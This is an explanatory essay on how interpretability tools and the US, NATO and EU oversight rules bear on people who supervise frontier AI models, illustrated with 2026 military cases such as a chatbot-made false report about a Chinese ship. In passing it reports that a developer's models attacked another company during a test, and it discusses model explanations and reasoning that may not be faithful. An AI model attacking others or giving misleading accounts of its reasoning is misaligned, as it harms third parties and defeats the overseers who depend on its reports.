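# What interpretability research would need to deliver for operators and compliance officers to oversee frontier AI models

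## Who oversees an AI model, and what interpretability research produces

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour by examining what happens inside it. Today it mostly studies large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The most capable general-purpose models of their time are called frontier models, and their developers usually keep the weights, the numbers set during training, private. Under rules for military and other high-stakes uses of AI, the people who work with a system should understand it and be able to trace its outputs. But researchers produce most interpretability results for other researchers.

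Suppose an intelligence analyst has two minutes to accept or reject a model's report that a walled compound in last night's satellite images is a grain depot. *A Guide to AI Interpretability* (2025), from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), opens with similar cases, including an image classifier that mistakes a military installation for harmless infrastructure. A researcher can spend days studying why a model finished one short sentence as it did. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, estimates that understanding the internal steps takes a few hours of human effort for a prompt of only tens of words, and experiments to check that interpretation take more time.

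The analyst is an operator, the person who uses an AI system's output in a live task and can accept, reject or stop it. Weeks later, a compliance officer may review the same claim, because someone must show from records that the unit used the system within the rules. Neither of them does research on models or can wait for it to be done.

### From text to activations and back

A language model does its work on numbers. Software cuts the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step moves information between token positions, and a second step, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, processes each position separately. Both steps add their result to a running total called the residual stream. In the simplified notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues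 (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, the total after three layers is

h₃ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + (Attn₂ + MLP₂) + (Attn₃ + MLP₃),

where h₀ is the vector for the original token and each bracket holds what one layer contributed. From the final total the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the computation again for the next.

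Activations are the numbers the model computes as it processes an input. Unlike the weights, they change from one input to the next.

Someone who holds all the weights can therefore recompute each activation and still not know why the model wrote "grain depot". ARI, an older kind of system, uses WordNet, a 1995 database of English words in which people entered by hand that "car" and "automobile" are synonyms. Anyone can look up that entry to see why ARI links the two words. A language model contains no such entry because, as Barez and colleagues put it, its designers specify how it learns, not what it learns.

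A reader also can't interpret a network by listing what each neuron, or individual unit, stands for. Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several concepts with no evident connection. A common explanation, known as the superposition hypothesis, is that a model encodes many more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, so the concepts have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues caution that this remains a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons can become polysemantic even in a network with enough neurons to represent each concept separately. Neurons are the easiest units to inspect, but because most don't represent a single concept, much interpretability research tries to find better units.

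### What the researcher sees

The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from activations. To build one for "this claim is unsupported", a researcher gathers texts whose claims are already correctly labelled, runs them through the model, saves the activations at some layer and fits a classifier, often logistic regression, to separate the two groups. The finished probe has a list of weights w and an offset b. Given a new activation h, it computes w·h + b and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The user sees only a score, such as 0.83, beside an answer or above each word. A high score means that the property can be decoded from the activations, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that property. Barez and colleagues count probing as mechanistic interpretability, the branch that looks for the internal parts and steps that cause a behaviour,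 only when researchers also intervene along the direction the probe has found and observe what changes.

A probe can only find what somebody thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders start without a list of properties and split activations into many features, each meant to stand for one concept. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its own input by way of an internal code. In the sparse kind, as Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, set out, a penalty discourages the use of many code units at once, so the network has to rebuild each activation from a few directions:

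h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …

Here each φ is a direction that the autoencoder learned, and each α is its strength on this input. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but not readable features. A person or another model names each feature afterwards by looking at the passages in which it is most active and noting what they have in common. The researcher gets a page for each feature, with a label, a column of text snippets and the tokens that the feature makes more or less likely.

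The best-known example is a feature Anthropic found that activates on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, including indirect descriptions and text in other languages. ARI treats it as an outlier and contrasts it with a feature that researchers labelled "word starts with the letter S", which very often stayed inactive on the word "short". A label summarizes the examples someone looked at, so it can be wrong about other examples.

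An attribution graph is a diagram of the features that led a model from one input to one output, with an estimated strength for each link between them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) introduces the method with an unfinished sentence whose next word should be the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, correctly answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas feed into features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote that answer.

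The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), describes how the graph is built. Because the model's own neurons are polysemantic, the researchers train a substitute for its MLPs, built from features that are easier to read, and draw the graph for this "replacement model". Extra nodes stand for whatever the substitute fails to reproduce. The strength of a link is the activation of the source feature multiplied by the weight of its connection to the target on that prompt. Even after software removes the minor links, the graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. A researcher explores it in an interactive diagram, labels features and merges related ones by hand to produce the simpler drawings in the published papers. Lindsey and colleagues treat a graph as a hypothesis, which they test in the original model. When they suppressed the Texas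 features and switched on those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, Anthropic acknowledges that sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs produce complex objects that trained researchers have to interpret. Plain-language readouts are meant to remove that step. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues adapt two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, writes a short text about an activation, and the other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training reduces the squared distance between the original and rebuilt vectors, ‖h − ĥ‖². This objective does not require legible English, so the researchers first train both copies on summaries that Claude wrote,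 and afterwards penalise the verbaliser for drifting from that style.

A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations in text. The user clicks a word in an ordinary transcript to see a few short paragraphs about the activation at that point. For a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the text for the end of the first line already mentions a rabbit, the rhyme that the model has yet to write. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced a public version on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) places the method in a growing family of "activation verbalisers", which also includes Activation Oracles, models trained to answer any question a user asks about an activation.

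In steering, unlike with the other tools, the researcher changes the model's activations while it runs in order to change its output. In the simplest case, she adds a multiple of a direction φ to an activation h, giving h + αφ. The direction can come from a sparse autoencoder. When Anthropic's researchers strengthened the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the model brought up the bridge whatever the prompt was about. The direction can also come from a readout. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the text about the rabbit to be about a mouse and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. They then added the difference at the line break, and in some of the new completions the couplet ended on "mouse". The researcher sees two completions side by side and can adjust the strength α. Steering can test an explanation and may also be a way to control the model, but a successful test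 does not guarantee control.

### One answer or the whole model, faithful or merely plausible

An attribution graph covers a single output on a single prompt. Someone who knows that the model passed through "Texas" on its way to "Austin" still knows little about how it will treat a forty-page intelligence summary, or even the same question in different words. An understanding of the model would support predictions about inputs that nobody has tried. Ameisen and colleagues work towards this by studying connections between features that hold across prompts, but many strong connections join features that are never active together and so have no effect in practice. The analyst with the satellite image can manage with an explanation of one output, but an official who declares a system fit for a whole class of tasks is relying, knowingly or not, on something closer to an understanding of the model.

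An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what caused the model's output, and plausible to the degree that it convinces a reader. A model might identify a compound in an image as a grain depot and explain that it has silos and a rail spur, as grain depots do. The analyst may well find this convincing even if the model took its answer from a place name in the image's caption. The analyst could not tell from the wording that the explanation was unfaithful.

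The same doubt applies to the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before an answer. It is often the only evidence of a model's internal process that an operator sees, but it is text the model produces, like the answer. The computation that Lindsey and colleagues trace takes place in the activations, whether or not any of it appears in the written reasoning.

Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful by intervening on the model. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) call an explanation faithful if changing the parts it names alters the target behaviour as predicted and leaves unrelated behaviour alone. Ameisen and colleagues ask whether the replacement model and the original respond alike to perturbations, because two systems can agree on every output and still work differently. Orgad and colleagues add that a faithful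 explanation may be useless to the person who has to act on it, since how well people understand an explanation is independent of how true it is. For example, an accurate list of four hundred features could be no help to someone who has two minutes to read it.

The distinction is pressing for plain-language readouts because they are so easy to read. Šekrst and Geld argue that successful reconstruction shows only that a text carries enough information to pick out the right activation, and that a text can do this while misdescribing what the activation does, just as the nickname Tiny can identify a very large man. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their training does not explicitly reward faithfulness, and they use independent methods to check what the readouts suggest. Anyone with the prompt can easily catch some errors, such as when one readout for the carrot couplet quoted a line about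 a white jacket that the prompt did not contain. A false statement about the model's reasoning is harder to expose because there is no original text to compare it with.

### Three users

Orgad and colleagues sort the audiences for interpretability by what each might do with it. Developers want ways to change a model's behaviour. End users, who must decide whether to trust or override an output, need a rationale in everyday terms. Auditors need summaries of the whole system. Operators and compliance officers closely resemble end users and auditors, and they differ from researchers in how much time they have and in the consequences of a mistake.

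| User | Question | Time available (illustrative) | Access to the model | Cost of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Which internal steps caused this behaviour? | Hours to days for one prompt | Weights and activations, if she works for the developer or studies a model with public weights | A false finding or a misdirected fix, which later experiments can correct |
| Operator | Can I rely on this output now? | Seconds to minutes | The output, and sometimes a chain of thought | Acting on a false claim or discarding a true one, perhaps irreversibly |
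| Compliance officer | Did we use the system within the rules, and can I prove it? | Days to weeks, after the event | Stored logs and the developer's documents | An undetected breach, or blame for the wrong person |

Access depends on the model as well as on the job. Anthropic (2025) released its graph-drawing software for popular models with public weights, and anyone with a browser can use it on Neuronpedia. An operator cannot use it on a frontier model whose weights stay with the developer, which is one of several barriers to adoption. Activations are also lost after the model runs unless somebody stores them or can rerun the same model on the same input, so what a compliance officer can find out in March about a decision made in January depends on what the system kept. A record is therefore the first of the five deliverables that the rules imply for overseers, followed by a basis, a warning,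 a correction and a reconstruction.

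## What the written rules ask overseers to understand and trace

The five deliverables follow from clauses that US, EU and NATO officials wrote for different purposes, some for weapons and some for civilian uses such as hiring and policing. No law or directive lists them. Most of these clauses concern documents, training and controls, and only a few concern the reasons for a single output, although several use words like "explainable" and "traceable" that sound like a demand for interpretability research.

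### The American and NATO texts

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, sets policy for weapons that find or engage targets with some independence from a person. It includes the five ethical principles for AI that the Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020. The "traceable" principle requires relevant personnel to have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods" behind the department's AI. It also requires the AI's methods, data sources and design documents to be transparent and open to audit.

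The principle concerns how developers built the system as a whole, what data they used and how the system operates, whereas tracing an output normally means following it back to whatever produced it. An officer could satisfy the principle by knowing what the developer trained a model on, how testers evaluated it and where it tends to fail, without knowing why it called one walled compound a grain depot. The principle also leaves open how much understanding is "appropriate" and which personnel are "relevant". A targeting officer presumably needs more than a maintenance technician, but neither can tell from the text when they know enough.

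The directive's rules for operators are more specific. Before the department fields an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, three top officials must verify that training and doctrine help operators and commanders understand "the functioning, capabilities, and limitations of the system's autonomy". They also check that the controls are "readily understandable to trained operators", for example because they show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will. Operators must get "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. They could know all of this without having seen the system's code.

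Designers of these weapons must also use technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". A model's fluent account of its own answer would not satisfy this clause if the people responsible for the model couldn't explain the technology themselves. The directive qualifies the requirement with "appropriate", so reviewers would probably accept a less than full explanation, such as what the developer trained the system to recognise and how often it failed in tests. A literal reading of the clause would seem to rule out frontier models, since even their developers can't fully explain how they work.

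Another of the 2020 principles, "governable", requires engineers to build AI so that it's possible to "detect and avoid unintended consequences" and to "disengage or deactivate" a system that behaves in unintended ways. An operator can press a stop button without understanding the system, but she has to notice the unintended behaviour first.

The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and anything that isn't a weapon system. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the department is not publicly known to use any frontier model within an autonomous weapon. An analyst who asks a model about a satellite image therefore probably works outside the directive, unless the model is part of a weapon system that identifies or ranks targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, argues that software that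 fuses sensor feeds and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours a more modest update. The 2020 principles are more relevant to the analyst because their wording covers all the department's "AI capabilities".

"Explainability and Traceability" is one of six principles in the *Summary of the NATO Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2021). It requires AI applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", with the help of review methods, sources and procedures, and requires NATO or its member states to have ways to verify and validate them. The principle defines neither term in its name. Like its American counterpart, it uses the word "appropriately" and could be satisfied by a good review process.

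### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, covers individual outputs in more detail, but Article 2 exempts systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption depends on the use, so the Act doesn't apply to an army analyst who assesses the compound with a frontier model, but it could apply to a police force that uses the same model to evaluate evidence in a criminal case. The Act is still useful for the military question because it specifies things that the defence texts leave vague.

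The EU AI Act's strictest operating rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those for recruitment, credit scoring, policing and border control. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Articles 12, 13 and 14 set out what the provider must build, and Article 26 sets out what the deployer must do.

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must allow the "automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, notice substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum log entries only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Software can record all of these from outside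 the model, without reading its activations.

Article 13 requires a system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". "Interpret" can mean explaining why the system produced an output, or only understanding what the output means. In the weaker sense, an official can interpret a score of 0.83 correctly if she knows that it estimates a probability, which population it applies to and how often such scores have been wrong, even if she doesn't know why the system gave this person 0.83. The instructions that the provider has to supply support the weaker reading. They must cover the system's accuracy and known risks, but they must cover its ability to provide information that explains its output only "where applicable". A provider whose system can't explain its outputs may therefore have nothing to describe on that point.

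Article 14, on human oversight, gives some support to the stronger meaning. It requires that the people overseeing a system be able to "correctly interpret" its output, taking into account "the interpretation tools and methods available". The word "available" ties the duty to the state of the art. If researchers produced a tool that officials could reliably use to find out why a system had scored one person at 0.83, a regulator could argue that the tool was now available and that providers had to include it. A provider could reply that the article mentions such tools only as an example. Neither reading is obviously wrong, but better interpretability research would make the regulator's easier to defend.

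The rest of Article 14 concerns supervision during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". They must stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output and to stop the system safely.

Under Article 26, deployers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months, to the extent that the logs are "under their control". This limit matters for frontier models because a developer that runs the model on its own servers may hold records that the deployer never receives.

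None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The December 2027 date covers stand-alone uses such as recruitment and policing, and the August 2028 date covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery.

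### What is in force in December 2026

American rules are changing quickly, and officials have not published all of them. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI throughout the military and intelligence agencies. It replaced an earlier national security memorandum and the guidance agencies had issued under it. It also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, with a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the department has issued the update. If it has, the clauses quoted above from the 2023 text may have changed.

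A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense about the risks of a rapid rewrite. He asked how the department would protect troops and allies if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement over the use of force.

The memorandum says that AI for national security has to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It doesn't use the words "explainable", "transparent" or "traceable". A system has "controllability" if people can monitor how it runs and what results from it, and can take "corrective action" when they need to. An agency could achieve this with a system that nobody understands, as long as its failures show up in time. "Steerability" means the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system", which is the definition in these texts closest to what interpretability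 researchers do. But ordinary training also shapes a model's internal behaviour, so an agency could meet this definition without interpretability tools.

Other parts of the framework are harder to examine from outside. The White House ordered a classified annex and a separate policy on how agencies govern AI in national security systems. In April 2026, two months before the memorandum, the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures the US armed forces use to decide what to strike. It did not announce the revision and has not published the document. Bloomberg reviewed a copy in June, and NDTV republished its report.

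According to that report, current practice keeps a "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action, and the doctrine envisions a move to systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". An operator who starts an action knows what she asked for and why, but one who monitors would have to recognise from the screen that the system has started something it shouldn't have. The doctrine cautions against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and commanders remain responsible for compliance with the law of war. The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

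Congress came closer to writing specific requirements. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee added rules on autonomous weapons and military AI to its draft of the annual defence authorisation bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Systems would have to let human operators supervise them, include ways to intervene or terminate, give controllers adequate monitoring data, and "maintain records of target selection data and logic". A repository would collect data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

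The word "logic" makes this clause the most demanding in the military texts and one of the least clear. In an older system that strikes any radar emitting on a listed frequency, the logic is a rule that an engineer can print out, but a neural network has no such rule. The department might satisfy the clause by storing the criteria that officers gave the system, the reasons the model wrote out, or its activations, which are very different records. The written reasons are the easiest to keep, but they may not accurately describe what caused the selection.

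These provisions are not law. According to *Defense Readout* (2026), a November briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, a procedural vote to begin debate on the bill in the Senate failed by 50 to 46 on 14 July, and the Senate had not returned to it since. The House passed its own version by 216 to 212 on 22 July, and committee staff were negotiating a compromise. At the start of December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described lawmakers as still circulating language on chip exports for the final bill. If Congress doesn't enact a final bill before 3 January 2027, both versions expire and the new Congress starts again.

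The defence act for fiscal year 2026, which Congress did pass, contains narrower measures. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, lists *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, which covers notification of waivers under Directive 3000.09. Senior officials can request a waiver of the directive's review process in cases of urgent military need. The act also requires the department to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Neither measure gives an operator a reason for any particular output.

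### Five deliverables

No single overseer is subject to every clause above, but together the clauses describe what an overseer would need in order to do the job that officials keep assigning to people. The table sorts the clauses by what someone must provide and to whom.

| Deliverable | Where it comes from | Main user | Time limit in the texts | Possible without looking inside the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
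| Record: model version, inputs, sources, output, who acted | EU Act, Articles 12 and 26; Senate draft, "target selection data" | Compliance officer | Logging is automatic; EU deployers keep logs at least six months | Yes |
| Basis: grounds for an output that the operator can check | EU Act, Articles 13 and 14; Directive 3000.09, "explainable by"; NATO principle | Operator | None | Partly: evidence for the claim, yes; what caused the output, only by indirect tests |
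| Warning: a signal during use that an output may be unreliable | EU Act, Article 14, "anomalies"; "governable" principle; NSPM-11, "monitor"; Senate draft, "monitoring data" | Operator | During use; no figure | Partly |
| Correction: a way to reject an output, stop the system or fix the fault | EU Act, Article 14; "governable" principle; NSPM-11, "corrective action" | Operator for the output; developer for the fault | "Timely" in Directive 3000.09; no figure | Yes for rejecting and stopping; partly for fixing |
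| Reconstruction: an account of what happened that an investigator can test | "Traceable" principle; EU Act, Article 12; Senate draft, "logic" and incident repository | Compliance officer or investigator | None for the account itself | Events, yes; causes inside the model, only partly |

The record is the most clearly stated of the five and the easiest to produce. When the analyst submits her satellite image, ordinary software around the model can save the image and its caption, the model's name and version, the settings and any documents that a search tool supplied. It can also save the answer, the time, the analyst's name and whether she accepted or rejected the claim. A digital fingerprint of each file lets a later reader check that nobody has altered it. All of this information exists outside the model, and the software would save it in the same way if people had written the answer.

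The Pentagon has required software teams since 8 September 2026 to record the "models, versions, and significant datasets" they use to generate or test code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The stated purpose is "traceability", which requires an inventory of these items rather than an explanation of how the models work.

A record can also be incomplete for reasons unrelated to interpretability. For example, a company can change a model without changing the name that customers see. The White House told agencies to ensure that no company can "materially modify" a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. To know which version answered at a given time, a compliance officer needs a contract with that kind of requirement and a version number that the developer vouches for.

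The "sources" in a record can also only show what the model received, not the basis for its answer. Software can list the twelve documents, but it can't determine which of them affected the answer, or whether the model ignored them all and relied on something it learned in training.

A basis has to give the operator something she can check for herself. For the grain depot, this might be two outlines on the image, one around the silos and one around the rail spur, so she can decide whether they are silos and a rail spur. Providing these outlines doesn't require examining the model's internals, and they would probably be enough under the weaker reading of Article 13, since they help her use the output appropriately.

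The outlines could still misrepresent what the model relied on. If it relied on the caption, it would go wrong wherever a caption was wrong, and its outlines would look just as convincing. Someone could test for this without looking inside the model by deleting the caption and running the model again. If the answer changes, the caption mattered. Such tests work when somebody suspects the right cause and can do the extra runs, but an operator with two minutes may have time for only one or two. Interpretability tools could help if they identified the caption as the cause without anyone having to guess.

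An operator who can completely check the evidence for a model's claim doesn't seem to need to know what caused the model to make it. If she has to decide whether a compound is a grain depot, the presence of silos is relevant whatever went on inside the model. The case for relying on evidence alone is much weaker when the model has summarised four hundred pages that she'll never read, because she is then trusting the model's selection, and a bad reason for that selection would matter a great deal.

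A warning helps an operator who doesn't yet suspect a problem. The texts require that she be able to notice anomalies but don't specify what should alert her. Software can provide much of this warning without looking inside the model. It can check whether the image is older than the question implies, run the model several times and flag disagreement, or compare the claim with another source. Targeting experts described one such comparison to Bloomberg, an automated check against public sites such as Google Maps that would flag possible anomalies for a human to review. A probe on the model's activations might catch problems that pass every outside check, or catch others sooner. It would have to add something to these simpler checks to be worth using.

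"Correction" can mean correcting a decision or correcting the model. An operator corrects a decision by rejecting the output or stopping the system, which requires a working control, the authority to use it and enough time. The developer corrects the model so that it doesn't repeat the error. Directive 3000.09 covers both. It requires clear procedures for operators to deactivate a system's functions. Before fielding an autonomous weapon that requires senior approval, officials must also verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough for "timely correction" of unintended behaviour. Developers can retrain a model or add a filter without knowing which internal steps went wrong. Steering and similar methods could make repairs more precise, but the operator on duty may only be able to reject the output.

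Reconstruction begins when the record is complete and somebody still wants to know why the model produced its output. The investigator may be a compliance officer, a military lawyer or an outside authority, and she has days or weeks rather than minutes. The record alone shows which image went in, what came out, what the screen displayed and who approved it. To explain the output, she needs an account she can test. Otherwise she has to rely on the model's own explanation or the developer's.

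She can test the model from outside by rerunning the same version on the same inputs, checking that it gives the same answer, and then changing one input at a time. This requires the developer to have kept the old version available and the record to include the settings that control how the model randomly picks each word. If removing the caption changes "grain depot" to "barracks", she has good evidence that the caption mattered. She still doesn't know how the model weighed the caption against the image, or whether it would weigh them the same way in other cases. Researchers use attribution graphs to try to answer such questions. No clause now in force clearly requires the answers, although the Senate's "logic" wording might if Congress adopted it.

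### No standard for accuracy or speed

A compliance officer can check whether a record is complete by comparing it with a list, but she has nothing comparable for the other four deliverables. For those, the texts rely on words such as "appropriate", "sufficiently", "adequate" and "timely". The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one that lets the operator intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", a deadline that depends on the weapon and the situation.

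The EU Act contains some figures, such as the six months for keeping logs and the 15 days that providers have, in most cases, to report serious incidents under Article 73. These limits govern storage and notification, so a provider could meet both without finding out why its system failed. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", which the provider must declare in the instructions, but this is the accuracy of the system's outputs. If a provider declared that a model identifies buildings correctly 94% of the time, an overseer still wouldn't know how often its explanations are faithful or its warnings are right.

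Officials had reasons to leave the numbers out. A single limit could hardly suit both a missile defence crew with seconds to act and an intelligence office with hours, and any figure written in 2020 would have been a guess about technology that didn't exist yet. But without figures somewhere, a vendor can add an explanation panel that is wrong half the time and call the product explainable, and a compliance officer has no clause to cite against it.

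A usable standard for warnings would need at least three numbers: the share of bad outputs the signal catches, the share of good outputs it flags by mistake, and the delay before a warning appears. Suppose an analyst reviews 200 claims, of which 10 are unsupported. A signal that catches 80% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of the others will raise 8 correct warnings and 19 false ones. The 80% catch rate alone would be misleading, because more than two thirds of the warnings are false. Whether that many false alarms is acceptable depends on how long each check takes and how much harm an error does, so the unit that uses the system would have to help set the limits.

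Such numbers may eventually come from documents that rank below these laws and principles. The White House gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI in national security, and the assessment framework that Congress ordered could also set thresholds. Either could include a test of whether explanations help operators make better decisions, though the memorandum does not require officials to measure that.

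## What reported failures in the field show was missing

No rule yet sets a numerical standard for how good a warning or explanation must be, so the most direct evidence of what overseers lack comes from cases where oversight failed or nearly failed. Four such cases became public in 2026. Three involve the US military, and the fourth involves a developer whose models attacked another company during a test. In most of these cases, people more obviously lacked a record or a source they could check than a way to see inside a model.

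### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship, and aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the report and discovered that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. One source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

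The author was an analyst at Special Operations Command. According to Ynetnews's summary of the CNN story, the analyst gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with signals intelligence (such as intercepted communications) from classified government databases, and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

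This put both the analyst and the officers who planned the interception in the operator's position. The analyst saw a chatbot's answer and could have rejected it. The officers saw a document in a format they were used to trusting, and learned only on closer inspection that AI had helped produce it.

Those officers could have used a **record** only if it came with the report. Software could have saved the analyst's whole session, and the report could have marked which statements came from the chatbot. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm in war, reports in its investigation *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, has created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. A label like that might have prompted somebody to check the ship report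 sooner. But the agency's then director also said that he wanted to use AI "for everything", and if every report carried the label, readers could not use it to decide which ones to check.

The **basis** would probably have helped most. BOL News' *AI-generated false report puts Chinese ship in U.S. crosshairs* describes officials finding the error by examining the underlying intelligence, so the evidence against the claim was apparently available. If the report had shown the manifest entry and the relevant intercept next to the claim about the cargo, its first reader might have seen the mismatch before any aircraft took off.

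How easily she would have noticed the error depends on what kind it was. If the chatbot invented the cargo, it would have had no passage to cite, and she could have seen that the citation was missing. If it combined a true statement about this ship with a true statement about another shipment, both citations would have been genuine and only the connection between them false. CNN's sources call the error a hallucination, which usually means AI output that sounds credible but is false. That description fits both kinds of error.

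Running the same question repeatedly, or using a probe for unsupported claims, might have produced a warning about the sentence on the cargo. But the warning would have appeared on the analyst's screen, and the second use of AI would probably have removed it, because a model asked for a standard report returns prose without scores or highlighting. The people preparing to board the ship would have seen the warning only if the software had carried it into the finished document. The analyst might also have ignored it. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI adds to the pressure to publish quickly and that younger analysts may trust it too readily. Such excessive trust is the automation bias that overseers are supposed to guard against under the EU's AI Act.

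**Correction** came late but worked. Officials used their authority to call off the operation. It isn't publicly known whether the command withdrew the report from everyone who had received it, or whether anyone changed the chatbot or how analysts use it.

Nobody has published a reconstruction of this case. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for the relevant inspectors general to investigate it and the strike on a school in Minab. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure. An inspector could rerun the analyst's question and test which documents affected the answer only if somebody had stored the session. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, so outsiders can't yet say how wrong the chatbot was.

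Much of the uncertainty arises because CNN could not identify the tool, or even establish whether it was a commercial product or a government one. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* quotes a former senior official who told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If this tool was such a copy, a company may hold the weights, in which case the military's own engineers could not have examined the activations.

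Without the tool's name, outsiders also can't tell whether the model was at fault. A chatbot that answers from databases often relies on separate search software to fetch documents. If that software fetched a file about the wrong ship, the model may have summarised it accurately, and a researcher who examined the model's activations would have found nothing wrong. Outsiders also don't know whether the tool displayed its sources and the analyst didn't open them, how often it makes such errors, or who still uses it. One source told CNN that the episode was not an isolated case. Officials also said that no single set of rules defines how to verify AI-generated information before using it for an operation.

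### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, US air strikes hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead differ. The Minab prosecutor's final count was 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). A UN mission reported 157 deaths (EconoTimes, 2026, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*). Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children (in The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). The prosecutor counted pupils and Bloomberg counted children, which may explain some of the difference.

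The people who approved the target were working from old information. US intelligence had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility, but by the time of the strike it had become a school. An analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. But the analyst used a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, and nobody updated the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old.

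CNN, by contrast, reported that US commanders went ahead after disregarding a warning that the intelligence was badly out of date, according to a story by the Azerbaijani news agency Report, *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026). In the Los Angeles Times account, an analyst's note about one building never reached the commanders. Both accounts can be true if the warning concerned the data in general, but they would call for different remedies. Connecting the databases would have delivered the analyst's note, though it would not have helped commanders who had already disregarded a warning.

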